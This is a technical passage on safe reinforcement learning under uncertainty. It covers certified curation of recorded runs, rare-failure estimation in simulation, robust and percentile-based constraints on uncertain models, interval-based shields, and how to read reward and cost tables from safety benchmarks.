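When an agent learns only from recorded runs, the designer may have no way to test the finished policy before using it. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) certifies the recorded runs instead. Its method selects the runs that look safest and trains a policy to imitate them. It guarantees with 90% confidence that at most 25% of the selected runs exceeded their cost budget.

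A neural network first learns to score recordings from pairs of short clips, each pair labelled only with which clip is safer. The method then draws 200 recordings at random, and a labeller marks each one as over or within budget. The method first tests the top 15% of recordings by score, then larger selections up to the top 70%.

For each selection, the test computes the probability of seeing this few over-budget recordings, or fewer, if just over 25% of the selection were over budget. The selection passes if that probability is at most 10%. The top 15% contains about 30 of the 200 labelled recordings, and it passes if at most 4 of those 30 are over budget. The method stops at the first failure and certifies the last selection that passed. If the first selection tested fails, the method certifies none and trains on a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

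This method does not require stricter tests, as the designer's choice among 100 candidate policies did. It can issue a false certificate only if the first selection in the fixed order to break the limit passes its test, which has at most a 10% chance of happening. The scores and the list of selections must be fixed before anyone draws the 200 recordings. The proof makes no assumption about how costs are distributed.

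The method certified a selection on 4 of 15 benchmark tasks. It certified none when the limit was 5%, because the samples were too small. The formula in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) requires at least 45 clean observations to certify a 5% limit at 90% confidence, and the top 15% usually contains only about 30 labelled recordings.

More labels help only if a clean enough selection exists. Haroon and Fleming prove that if every selection breaks the limit, the chance of a certificate is at most 10%, however many recordings the labeller checks. On one navigation task with a clean enough selection, they calculate that 200 labels give a 66% chance of a certificate and 360 would give 90%.

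A certificate is weak evidence on a task where the method rarely issues one. In repeated draws of the labelled sample, the method certified a simulated four-legged robot's data less than 1% of the time, and every one of those certificates was false. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits how often a draw produces a false certificate and counts draws with no certificate as correct. The share of issued certificates that are false has no such limit. The method reports the estimated chance of certification along with the certificate, and the designer should check both.

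A clean training set does not guarantee a safe policy. The policies stayed within budget on average on 12 of the 15 tasks, including many where the method had refused. But on a swimming task, the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20, even though only 14.5% of the selected recordings were over budget. Haroon and Fleming also tested the finished policies in simulation and, pooling all 15 tasks, put the probability that an episode exceeds its budget at 0.224, compared with 0.627 for policies that imitated every recording. The pooled figure doesn't certify the policy for any single task. The labels came from the benchmarks' own cost functions, so the experiments also don't show how well the method works with human judgements.

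### Making rare failures common in simulation

A designer with a simulator can do better than waiting for failures to happen by chance. *Importance sampling* runs the simulation with disturbances that cause more failures, then corrects for having done so. If $g$ is the true probability density of a disturbance $x$ and $h$ is the one used in the simulation, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(x_i\text{ causes a failure})\,\frac{g(x_i)}{h(x_i)}.$$

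A failure that the simulation made a thousand times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure.

In the corridor example, if the disturbance is Gaussian and each wall is 4 standard deviations away, the robot hits the right-hand wall with probability 0.00003. Estimating this probability to within 10% takes about 3 million ordinary runs. If the designer centres the disturbances on the right-hand wall instead of on zero, about half of the runs hit it, and about 450 runs are enough for the same accuracy.

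But those runs practically never reach the left-hand wall, which is now 8 standard deviations from the centre of the disturbances. The designer would report a collision probability of 0.00003 with a small apparent error, when the true figure is 0.00006. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states the formal condition that the simulated disturbances must be able to produce every failure. The disturbances in the corridor example meet this condition, but the estimate is still wrong in practice. Centring half of the runs on each wall fixes it, but the designer has to know that there are two walls. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, a 2025 paper on subset simulation, addresses problems with several separate kinds of failure, which it describes as common in engineering.

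The weights also rule out the Clopper–Pearson bound, which requires a simple count of failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with its own guarantee for a finite number of samples.

*Importance splitting* divides the path to failure into stages, without changing how likely each disturbance is. For a collision, the stages might be coming within 5 metres of a person, then 2 metres, then half a metre. The simulator copies the runs that reach one stage and continues them with fresh randomness to see what fraction reach the next. Multiplying these fractions gives an estimate of the probability of failure. If a one-in-a-million failure has six stages, each with probability 0.1, then 1,000 runs per stage estimate it to within about 23%, provided the errors at different stages are independent. Ordinary simulation would need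 about 18 million runs for the same accuracy.

Designers can use splitting without knowing the probability density of the disturbances, but they need a simulator that can save a run and restart it from the middle, and a function that ranks states by how close they are to failure. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) reports that splitting's efficiency depends strongly on where the designer places the stages. Some failures have no useful stages. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) found earlier automatic ranking methods ineffective when a failure depends on the unlikely timing of events. For example, distance to the nearest person poorly predicts collisions caused by sudden brake failure.

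Both techniques estimate the probability of failure in the simulator, and neither can reveal a kind of accident that the simulator leaves out.

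## Allowing for an uncertain model

A simulator can also assign the wrong probability to a familiar accident. A robot whose model may be wrong is in a different position from one that faces a known risk, even if both use the same accident probability.

Two fleets of delivery robots can have the same collision probability on their next trip but very different risks of many collisions. In the first fleet, every trip has a collision probability of 0.001. In the second, there is a 1% chance that the supplier fitted the whole fleet with faulty brakes, which would make the collision probability 0.1 on every trip. If the brakes are sound, the robots never collide. Averaged over both possibilities, the second fleet's collision probability on the next trip is also 0.001. Over 1,000 trips, the first fleet will have about one collision on average. The second will most likely have none, but it has a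 1% chance of having about a hundred.

The doubt about the brakes is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from not knowing the true model. More data can reduce it. Fifty trial runs would expose faulty brakes 99.5% of the time, but no amount of data would make the first fleet safer.

### How a learned model understates risk

Suppose the robot's model comes from 1,000 trial runs on the long route, one of which ended in a collision. The model gives the route a collision probability of 0.001, so a planner that uses this estimate without allowing for error accepts the route at a tolerance of 0.001. But the true probability could be as high as 0.0047, by the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound.

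Planning makes such errors more likely to matter, for the same reason that the best of 100 tested policies may have done best by luck. Suppose there are 20 equally profitable routes, each with a true collision probability of 0.003, and the model is estimated from 1,000 trial runs on each. There is a 98.8% chance that at least one route had no more than one collision and so appears to meet the tolerance. The planner will pick such a route, and the robot's true collision risk will be three times the tolerance.

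Small errors also add up over a run. If a policy's violation probability at each of 100 steps is 0.00005 instead of the model's 0.00001, the probability of a violation during the run is about 0.005 instead of 0.001.

### Requiring the limit to hold in every plausible model

A robust constraint has to hold for every model in an *ambiguity set* $\mathcal{P}$, which contains the transition probabilities that the designer considers plausible. A robust CMDP usually applies the same caution to the reward:

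$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}J(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}J_c(\pi,P)\le d.$$

A robust chance constraint replaces $J_c$ with the violation probability and $d$ with $\delta$. The model that gives the lowest reward may not be the one that gives the highest cost.

Most methods assume that the set is *rectangular*, meaning that the worst case can combine any plausible probabilities in one state with any plausible probabilities in another. Some rectangular sets also treat each action separately, while others link the actions available in the same state. Either assumption lets the designer adapt the standard algorithms for ordinary MDPs (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). The calculation can work backwards because the worst case in one state doesn't restrict the others. Without such an assumption, finding the worst case for even a single policy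 is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, according to *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025).

This convenient approach exaggerates the risk. Suppose a new route has ten stretches, and the robot has driven each one 10,000 times, with ten collisions on each. The estimated collision probability for the whole route is about 0.010. To be 95% confident about all ten stretches at once, the designer can allow a 0.5% chance of error on each, which gives an upper bound of 0.0021 per stretch. The worst case puts every stretch at its bound, which raises the total to about 0.021. If the errors are independent, the data are extremely unlikely to understate all ten risks by that much.

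### A percentile instead of the worst case

Erick Delage and Shie Mannor proposed a less cautious alternative in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010). Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, recount that its motive was the conservatism of robust policies. The designer starts with a probability distribution over models, which in a Bayesian analysis combines prior beliefs with data, and maximises the expected return $y$ that the policy achieves with probability at least $1-\epsilon$:

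$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\;y\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr_M\big(J(\pi,M)\ge y\big)\ge1-\epsilon.$$

The probability here is over models $M$, not over runs. The equivalent safety requirement has two tolerances:

$$\Pr_M\big(p(\pi,M)\le\delta\big)\ge1-\epsilon,$$

where $p(\pi,M)$ is the chance of a violation on one run if $M$ is the true model. For the route with ten stretches, if every collision probability was equally plausible before the trials, the 95th percentile of the total is about 0.013, compared with 0.021 in the worst case.

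How hard this problem is to solve depends on what is uncertain. If only the rewards are uncertain and they follow a normal distribution, it becomes a *second-order cone programme*, a convex problem that standard software handles well. If only the transition probabilities are uncertain and they follow a Dirichlet distribution, a common way to express beliefs about unknown probabilities, the problem is intractable and the designer has to approximate the solution.

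The percentile also depends on the prior, especially when violations are rare. After 1,000 collision-free runs, a uniform prior gives a 95th percentile of 0.003 and the Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives 0.0019. A designer could therefore certify 0.002 by switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior. The calculation for the ten stretches assumed that their errors were independent. If the trials missed something that affects every stretch, such as wet leaves, the worst case may be closer to the truth.

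### When only part of the distribution is known

A *distributionally robust* chance constraint covers every distribution of the total cost $Z$ in a set $\mathcal{F}$:

$$\min_{F\in\mathcal{F}}\;\Pr_F(Z\le d)\ge1-\delta.$$

The Cantelli constraint is an example. It holds for every distribution with a given mean and variance, so $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of those distributions.

Nguyen and colleagues apply the idea to rewards. They assume known transitions and an unknown table of rewards, one for each state and action, whose distribution is only partly known. Given an occupancy measure $x$, they maximise the expected return $y$ that the policy achieves with probability at least $1-\delta$ under every distribution in the set. For a known mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, this becomes

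$$\mu^{\top}x-\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}\;\big\lVert\Sigma^{1/2}x\big\rVert\ge y,$$

which has the same multiplier as the Cantelli constraint. If the true covariance may be up to $k$ times the estimate, the multiplier grows by $\sqrt{k}$. At $\delta=0.01$ and $k=1.5$ it rises from about 10 to about 12.

The set can also contain all distributions within some distance of a reference distribution. The choice of distance determines which problem the designer has to solve.

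| Ambiguity set for the rewards | Rewards of any size | Rewards that cannot be negative |
|---|---|---|
| Moments: mean and covariance equal or close to given values | Second-order cone programme | Copositive programme |
| Divergence: close to a normal distribution | Second-order cone programme | – |
| Wasserstein: close to the recorded data | Second-order cone programme with some whole-number variables | Biconvex programme |

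Copositive programmes are hard in general, and a solver for a biconvex one may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal.

The distance also affects which accidents the set can include. Divergences compare the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same outcome, and many are infinite if one distribution allows an outcome that the other rules out. A divergence set around recorded data may therefore exclude every distribution in which an unrecorded accident can happen. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move and how far. Moving a probability of 0.001 from a cost of 0 to a cost of 10 adds up to a distance of only 0.01, so even a fairly small set can include an unrecorded accident.

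In this model the reward table is random but stays fixed, and the return is an average over runs. A tolerance of 1% therefore allows a 1% chance that the table is worse than planned for, but does not limit the share of bad runs.

### A certificate that covers every policy

Lu and Yi treat the transitions as uncertain and the rewards and costs as known. Their limit applies to the probability that a run's total cost exceeds its budget. Their algorithm has four steps:

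1. For each state and action, draw $n$ next states from a simulator and record the frequencies $\hat P$.
2. Around each set of frequencies, build a confidence set $\mathcal{C}_{s,a}$ of all distributions $p$ with
$$\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)\ln\frac{\hat P(s'|s,a)}{p(s')}\le\frac{(m-1)\ln(n+1)+\ln(K/\eta)}{n},$$
where $m$ is the largest possible number of next states, $K$ the number of state–action pairs and $\eta$ the permitted chance that some set misses the truth.
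3. Compute each policy's violation probability with the recursion for a known model, but use the worst distribution in the confidence set at every step:
$$\bar q_t(s,b)=\max_{p\in\mathcal{C}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\bar q_{t+1}(s',b'),\qquad a=\pi_t(s,b),$$
where $b'$ is the budget left after the action's cost.
4. Among the policies that pass with a slightly stricter tolerance than $\delta$, choose the one with the highest estimated reward. If none passes, return "UNRESOLVED".

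The left-hand side in step 2 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the recorded frequencies to the candidate distribution. In this direction, the divergence stays finite when the candidate gives positive probability to an outcome that has not yet occurred, so the set can include distributions in which unseen accidents are possible.

The certificate also removes the need for fresh runs after choosing among many policies. The confidence sets are for the transition probabilities, and if they all contain the true values, the worst-case bound holds for every policy at once, including one the algorithm picked after seeing the data.

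### The long route after 10,000 clean draws

For the delivery robot, $K=3$, because it has one decision and three options, and $m=2$, because each option leads either to a collision or to a safe finish. Let $\eta=0.05$, and suppose that 10,000 draws of the long route contained no collision. The recorded frequency of a safe finish is 1, so the divergence from a candidate with collision probability $p$ is $-\ln(1-p)$. The set therefore contains every $p$ with

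$$-\ln(1-p)\le\frac{\ln 10{,}001+\ln 60}{10{,}000}\approx0.00133,$$

which means collision probabilities up to about 0.0013. At a tolerance of 0.001, the algorithm rejects the long route despite its perfect record.

| Draws without a collision | Largest collision probability in the set | Clopper–Pearson bound for one route |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0003 |
| 20,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00015 |
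| 100,000 | 0.00016 | 0.00003 |

Certifying 0.001 takes at least 13,600 clean draws, compared with 3,000 in a test of one fixed policy. Most of the difference comes from the $\ln(n+1)$ term.

A record with no collisions also makes this route look safer than it is, because its true collision probability is 0.001. About ten collisions in 10,000 draws would be typical, and the set would then extend to 0.0036. More data would not help much, because a valid set always includes the true value, so a route exactly at its limit cannot pass a stricter test.

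Standing still also fails if the algorithm's only evidence about it is 10,000 collision-free draws. The uncertainty set for standing still then extends to 0.0013 as well, and the algorithm returns UNRESOLVED. To get any policy at this tolerance, the designer has to specify that a parked robot does not collide.

### What the safety margin costs

Lu and Yi compare their algorithm's reward with that of the best policy whose violation probability is at least $\rho$ below the tolerance. To come within $\varepsilon$ of that reward while meeting the original limit, the algorithm needs a total number of draws of order

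$$K\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2}\right),$$

up to logarithmic factors and a factor of $m$. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

The second term comes from certifying safety. If the true distribution at each step is within a divergence $r$ of the estimate, the total divergence over $H$ steps is at most $Hr$. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs by at most $\sqrt{Hr/2}$. The radius $r$ shrinks roughly as $1/n$, so $n$ must grow as $H/\rho^2$ to keep the difference below $\rho$. With discounting, $H$ is about $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the designer instead added a separate allowance for error at every step, the total error would grow with $H$ rather than $\sqrt H$, and $n$ would have to grow as $H^2/\rho^2$.

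The margin cannot exceed the tolerance, so $1/\rho^2$ is at least a million when $\delta=0.001$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the second term is at least 100 million draws per state–action pair. This figure is probably far too pessimistic for rare violations, because the formula has to cover the hardest problems at any tolerance. The robot's bound fell below 0.001 after 13,600 clean draws.

A second algorithm by Lu and Yi trains randomised policies from sampled runs, without estimating transitions, and validates the result on fresh runs. It needs $2\ln(2/\eta)/\rho^2$ validation runs for one constraint. To be reasonably sure of accepting a policy with a violation probability of 0.0005 at $\delta=0.001$, the algorithm needs about 30 million validation runs. The Clopper–Pearson test in the previous section gave such a policy a 90% chance of passing with 25,500 runs, so a designer who only wants a safety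 check at a small tolerance should count failures instead.

The main algorithm's guarantee covers only deterministic policies. The algorithm needs a known limit on the number of possible next states, a simulator that the designer can query anywhere, and a solver for the planning problem in step 4. Like "No Solution Found", an UNRESOLVED output may mean only that there is too little data.

Lu and Yi tested the algorithm on a simulated electricity grid, where a battery charges and discharges to limit overloads on the lines. The tolerated violation probability was 0.15, which is 150 times the robot's. With 1,500 draws per state–action pair, the algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best permitted policy in all 60. A comparison method, which used Markov's inequality to replace the chance constraint with an expected-cost budget, returned no policy with 10,000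 draws or fewer. With the true model, this replacement reduced the return by only about 0.2%, from 4.464 to 4.455.

### How caution accumulates

After 10,000 clean draws, the worst-case collision probability on the long route is 0.0013 for one trip, 0.013 for ten trips and 0.74 for 1,000 trips. These figures are not exaggerated, because the same unknown probability applies to every trip. The worst case for the route with ten stretches was exaggerated because each stretch had its own unknown probability, and the calculation assumed that all ten were high at once.

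Enlarging the ambiguity set can only raise a policy's worst-case risk. The robust version of the minimum-risk test asks whether

$$\min_\pi\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}p(\pi,P)\le\delta,$$

and the left-hand side never falls as the set grows. If the robot has to deliver and $\delta=0.001$, no policy passes after 10,000 clean draws on the long route, but the long route passes after 20,000, provided the margin is small. An empty feasible set may therefore reflect a lack of data rather than a dangerous task. Before turning to the usual responses to an infeasible constraint, such as raising the tolerance or adding a safer action, the designer should work out how many more draws would settle the question.

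### Why raising and lowering a price can fail

Lagrangian training relies on *strong duality*, which means that penalizing cost with the right multiplier gives the same optimal value as enforcing the constraint. An ordinary CMDP has this property if some policy keeps its expected cost strictly below the budget. A robust CMDP may not, and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example where it fails.

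The agent starts at home, where it earns 1 per step towards its main objective. It can stay, or it can try to visit a second state, where it earns 1 towards a constraint and then returns home. The attempt succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. For the main objective the worst case is 0.75, because the agent is then away more often. For the constraint it is 0.25. With $\gamma=0.5$, an agent that tries with probability $x$ at every step has worst-case totals of

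$$V_0=\frac{4}{2+0.75x},\qquad V_1=\frac{0.5x}{2+0.25x}.$$

Suppose the constraint requires $V_1\ge1/9$. The best policy that meets it has $x\approx0.47$ and gives $V_0=1.700$. If a multiplier $\lambda$ replaces the constraint, the agent maximises $V_0+\lambda(V_1-1/9)$. At $\lambda\approx2.45$, never trying ($x=0$) and always trying ($x=1$) both score 1.727, while the policy that solves the constrained problem scores only 1.700. That policy is not optimal at any other $\lambda$ either. The difference of 0.027 is the duality gap. Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22, but they calculate it with a threshold of 1, which no policy can meet because $V_1$ is at most 2/9.

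In an ordinary CMDP, the agent could toss a coin at the start to choose between never trying and always trying, and some policy that looks only at the current state would have the same occupancy measure and totals. With an uncertain model, the occupancy measure depends on the true probabilities, so a policy that matches the coin toss in one model does not match it in another. The coin toss itself still meets the constraint exactly in the worst case, where it earns 1.727. Ganguly and colleagues describe an earlier method for which strong duality holds because it draws its policy from an ensemble of the policies it has learned so far.

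Two methods from 2025 use a single policy and no Lagrange multiplier. Both treat the transition probabilities as uncertain and assume that a separate procedure can compute a policy's worst-case reward and cost.

Ma and colleagues' algorithm checks the constraints in every round. If the policy breaks one by more than a set tolerance, the algorithm improves the policy on that constraint alone. Otherwise it works on the reward, and it keeps the best acceptable policy found so far. In a small grid world with a worst-case cost limit of 0.2, it learned a longer path that stayed safe when the floor became slippery, while a non-robust version took the shortest path. The guarantee is weak for strict limits because both the loss of reward and the violation of the constraint may include an error term proportional to the width of the ambiguity set. The paper's first version missed this term. After 10,000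 clean draws, the robot's set has a width of 0.0013, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.001.

Ganguly and colleagues combine reward and safety in one objective. They minimise costs throughout, so $J_0$ here is a cost that stands in for the reward:

$$\min_\pi\;\max\Big\{\frac{J_0(\pi)}{\lambda},\;J_c(\pi)-d+\xi\Big\},$$

with both quantities at their worst-case values. Each update reduces whichever term is larger, so the algorithm works on safety until the policy is comfortably within its limit. If the best policy meets the limit with a known margin $\xi$, the method finds a policy that fully satisfies the constraint and is within $\epsilon$ of the best, in a number of updates of order $1/(\xi^2\epsilon^2)$. The number grows without bound as the margin shrinks, like the sample sizes in the section on feasibility. On four small tasks with $\gamma=0.995$, it ran 2.8 to 6 times as fast as an earlier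 method that searches for the best achievable objective by repeated halving.

### Constraining several learned models at once

When the model is a neural network or another flexible function, the designer usually cannot compute a worst case over all plausible versions of it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead draws a finite number of models and requires the policy to meet a slightly tightened expected-cost budget in each. The uncertainty is in the transitions, and the resulting problem is a CMDP with one cost constraint per sampled model.

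Their guarantee uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. If enough functions are sampled, at least one is probably close to the true dynamics, so a policy that is safe in all of them is probably safe in reality. If a sampled function has a chance of $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, of being close enough in one state variable, 95% confidence takes about 440 samples for a system with one variable and 1.5 billion for a system with four. Vignola and colleagues observe that far fewer are enough in practice, but the proof does not cover these smaller numbers. The tightening also grows with the square of the run's length, so doubling the length quadruples it. The designer also has to know a policy that is safe in every model initially considered plausible.

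In two simulated balancing tasks, with five training runs each, the method stayed within its limit throughout learning. A version that applied the constraint only to the average model broke the limit in both tasks. The researchers also used an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained to make the same predictions, to train a remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions a second. In three training runs, the car started from a policy trained on recorded drives and improved its reward while staying within its limit on collision damage. When the researchers constrained only the ensemble's average estimate, the car had higher costs. The Gaussian-process guarantee does not extend to ensembles, so the evidence for the car's safety comes from those three runs.

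In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a *safety filter*, which replaces a proposed action with the nearest one it classifies as safe. The filter learns to avoid both failures and situations in which the predictions of an ensemble of networks differ too much. New data reduce these differences, so the filter gradually permits more actions. On a simulated cart with a pole and a simulated walking robot, they report at least a hundredfold reduction in failures during training compared with established methods. They also state that safety carries over only where the model is accurate. Networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong, and the filter may then allow an unsafe action.

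### Shields built from intervals

A *shield* limits the actions an agent may take, both during and after training. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build one without knowing the transition probabilities. They sample each action, compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition, and find the lowest violation probability achievable from each state under the worst-case probabilities in those intervals. The agent starts with a violation budget equal to its tolerance. The rule for carrying the budget forward resembles Brahmanage and Kumar's, but it uses the worst-case probabilities and lets the agent mix in an action that would not fit the budget alone. The agent can learn within these limits using a standard algorithm.

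If the true probabilities lie in the intervals, every policy that the shield permits is safe, and the shield permits every policy that is safe in all models in the set. The experiments used two versions of three small environments, between 10 and 20,000 samples per state–action pair, and 95% confidence intervals. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to exist. Once a shield existed, the agents met their safety threshold, and as samples increased, their reward approached that of an agent with the true model. Agents whose shield was built from simple estimates, without intervals, often broke the threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. The researchers measured safety on 15 episodes per training run. Even if none of the 15 episodes has a violation, the violation probability could be as high as 18%, so only the proof supports the shield's safety at strict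 tolerances.

If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the proof must also assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, because no number of clean samples can otherwise rule out a rare one. Results for tolerances below that minimum depend on this assumption. With a minimum of 0.001, three states, three actions and 95% confidence, about 7,000 clean draws are enough to conclude that the long route can never cause a collision. But if the true collision probability is 0.0001, there is a 50% chance of seeing 7,000 clean draws, and the shield would then permit the route at a tolerance of 0.00001, a tenth of the real risk.

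### When the true environment lies outside the set

A confidence set covers sampling error under the conditions in which the designer collected the data. Suppose all 10,000 clean draws came from summer, and winter ice raises the long route's collision probability to 0.02. The set's upper limit is still 0.0013, about a fifteenth of the winter risk. A million more summer draws would shrink the set further and make the designer more confident in a figure that is wrong for winter.

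The designer can widen the set by hand to include ice, but its size is then a judgement and not a statistical result. With a set that wide, the robot also can't take the long route in summer. Putting the weather in the state is better. Icy days then have their own confidence set, which is very wide because there is hardly any data on them, so the robot can drive in summer and stand still on ice until someone has tested it there.

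This works only for conditions that somebody thought to record. For other conditions, the designer can monitor quantities that change before anyone is hurt, such as the robot's stopping distance, and take the robot out of service when the measurements no longer fit any model in the set.

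## Reading reward and cost results at tight budgets

Most evidence on how training methods behave under strict limits comes from simulated benchmarks, which are standard tasks for comparing methods. The best known is Safety Gymnasium, which extends OpenAI's Safety Gym. In its navigation tasks, a robot drives to goals, pushes a box or circles inside a boundary, and incurs costs for touching hazards, displacing objects or leaving the permitted area. In its velocity tasks, a hopping or swimming robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit.

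Researchers usually set the cost budget in Safety Gymnasium at 25 per episode, which is a very loose limit for a robot working near people. If each step in contact with a hazard costs 1, this budget allows 25 such steps in every episode, or 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the others.

DSRL, a benchmark for learning from recorded data, divides each policy's cost by the budget. The same policy, with an average cost of 4, has a normalised cost of 0.4 at a budget of 10 and 0.1 at a budget of 40. A budget of zero requires an adjustment to avoid dividing by zero. DSRL also rescales rewards using the range of returns in the recorded data. The highest return may come from a run that exceeded the budget, so the best safe policy may reach a normalised reward of only 0.5.

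### One set of runs, several rankings

Wagner and colleagues compared their method, SB-TRPO, with ten others on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, using a cost limit of zero. The others were three Lagrangian methods (PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO), the controller by Stooke and colleagues (CPPO-PID), CPO, and five later methods. Each method ran for 20 million steps with five seeds (training runs that start from different random networks). The results are averages over the latest 50 episodes of training.

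The comparison uses average reward and cost, plus two measures that depend on whether an episode contained any violation. *Safety probability* is the fraction of episodes with no violation. *Safe reward* is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. The table gives all four measures for Point Goal, where a small robot drives to a goal among hazards and fragile vases.

| Method | Reward | Mean cost | Safety probability | Safe reward |
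|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 0.34 | 2.2 |
| PPO-Lag | 2.8 | 42 | 0.47 | 1.3 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.11 | 17 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| P3O | 0.05 | 36 | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| RCPO | 0.00 | 12 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 0.86 | −1.3 |
| PCPO | −1.6 | 18 | 0.81 | −1.3 |
| CPPO-PID | −2.3 | 17 | 0.81 | −1.8 |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 0.88 | −2.2 |

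CUP has the highest reward, FOCOPS the highest safe reward, and C-TRPO the lowest cost and the highest safety probability. No method met the cost limit of zero. Seven of the eleven would have met the usual budget of 25, even though between 12% and 32% of their episodes contained a violation.

Two methods can have the same mean cost but different safety probabilities, because one may concentrate its violations in fewer episodes. SB-TRPO and PCPO both have a mean cost of 18, but SB-TRPO broke the limit in 32% of episodes and PCPO in 19%. Dividing cost by those shares gives about 56 per unsafe episode for SB-TRPO and 95 for PCPO. PCPO was safer if any contact is a disaster, but the two were equally safe if harm grows with time in contact.

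Safe reward combines safety and performance in one number, but that number depends on where the reward scale has its zero. If the benchmark's designers had added 3 to the return of every episode, the best behaviour would be the same, but SB-TRPO's safe reward would rise by $0.68\times3$, to about 3.6, and would overtake FOCOPS's, which would rise by only $0.34\times3$, to about 3.2. When an episode's return is negative, a violation improves its safe reward, because unsafe episodes count as zero. This is why CPO's safe reward of −1.3 is better than its plain reward of −1.5.

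Wagner and colleagues compare safe reward only among methods with a safety probability of at least 0.5. On Point Goal, this excludes FOCOPS and ranks SB-TRPO first. A minimum of 0.75 would also exclude SB-TRPO, and the best remaining method would be TRPO-Lag, which earns almost no reward. An owner should apply the minimum that their use requires, and 0.5 is far too low for most uses.

### Would standing still score as well?

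In the Goal tasks, the robot earns reward for approaching the goal and loses it for moving away. A parked robot therefore earns zero reward, and it should incur no cost unless it starts in contact with something. The last four methods in the table did worse than a parked robot on both measures, losing reward and breaking the limit on 12% to 19% of episodes.

If standing still is permitted on this task, the best reward under a zero cost limit is at least zero, so CPO's −1.5 is lower than the limit requires. These policies are also less safe than the most cautious behaviour available, so calling them overly cautious would be misleading. In videos of a similar task with a car, the policies trained with CPO and C-TRPO kept away from the area containing the goals and hazards. Part of the remaining cost probably comes from the randomness in the policies' actions during training, when the researchers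 took the measurements.

The same check helps with low costs. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom, in which the agent sees only images and can always avoid costs. In the hardest version of one task, Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items in a room that also contains harmful ones. A method that subtracted costs from the reward finished with an average cost of 0.02, the lowest of the six methods, but its average reward was only 0.01, so it had learned to collect almost nothing. P3O finished with an average reward of 14.29 and an average cost of 4.19.

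A benchmark table is much easier to interpret if it includes an agent that does nothing and one trained without any cost limit. The inactive agent's reward is the minimum that any useful policy has to beat, and the unconstrained agent's cost shows whether the limit restricts anything. In *CRAX*, a benchmark that runs robot tasks similar to those of Safety Gymnasium on graphics processors, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that on the easiest level of two tasks, even an agent that ignored costs stayed within the budget of 25. At that level, a difference in reward between two methods reflects how well they learn rather than how much reward they give up to stay within the budget.

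### Tasks where a zero limit costs little

On Hopper Velocity, where a one-legged robot must hop forward without exceeding a speed limit, Wagner and colleagues found that three methods had a safety probability of 1.0 (after rounding) and earned substantial reward. FOCOPS earned 970, CPO 880 and SB-TRPO 860. The standard deviations across seeds ranged from 185 to 377, so these differences are too small to rank the three methods by reward.

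CPO therefore did well at a limit of zero on one task and worse than a parked robot on another. A likely reason is that the hopper can obey the limit by slowing down, while the robot in Point Goal has to pass close to hazards to earn any reward. The hopper's violations also depend directly on its speed, which it can vary gradually, whereas a robot that narrowly misses a hazard incurs no cost and learns nothing from the near miss.

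C-TRPO was also safe on Hopper Velocity but earned a reward of only 4.2. The limit does not explain this low reward, because CPO earned 880 on the same task at the same limit. The clearest way to show that a policy is overly conservative is to find another policy that meets the same limit and earns more, which does not require knowing the best attainable reward.

On Car Circle, CPO and SB-TRPO both had a safety probability of 0.99, but SB-TRPO earned a reward of 7.5 and CPO earned 0.96. This is the strongest result for SB-TRPO in the comparison because the methods were equally safe and the reward difference is several times the spread across seeds.

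### How the settings affect the comparison

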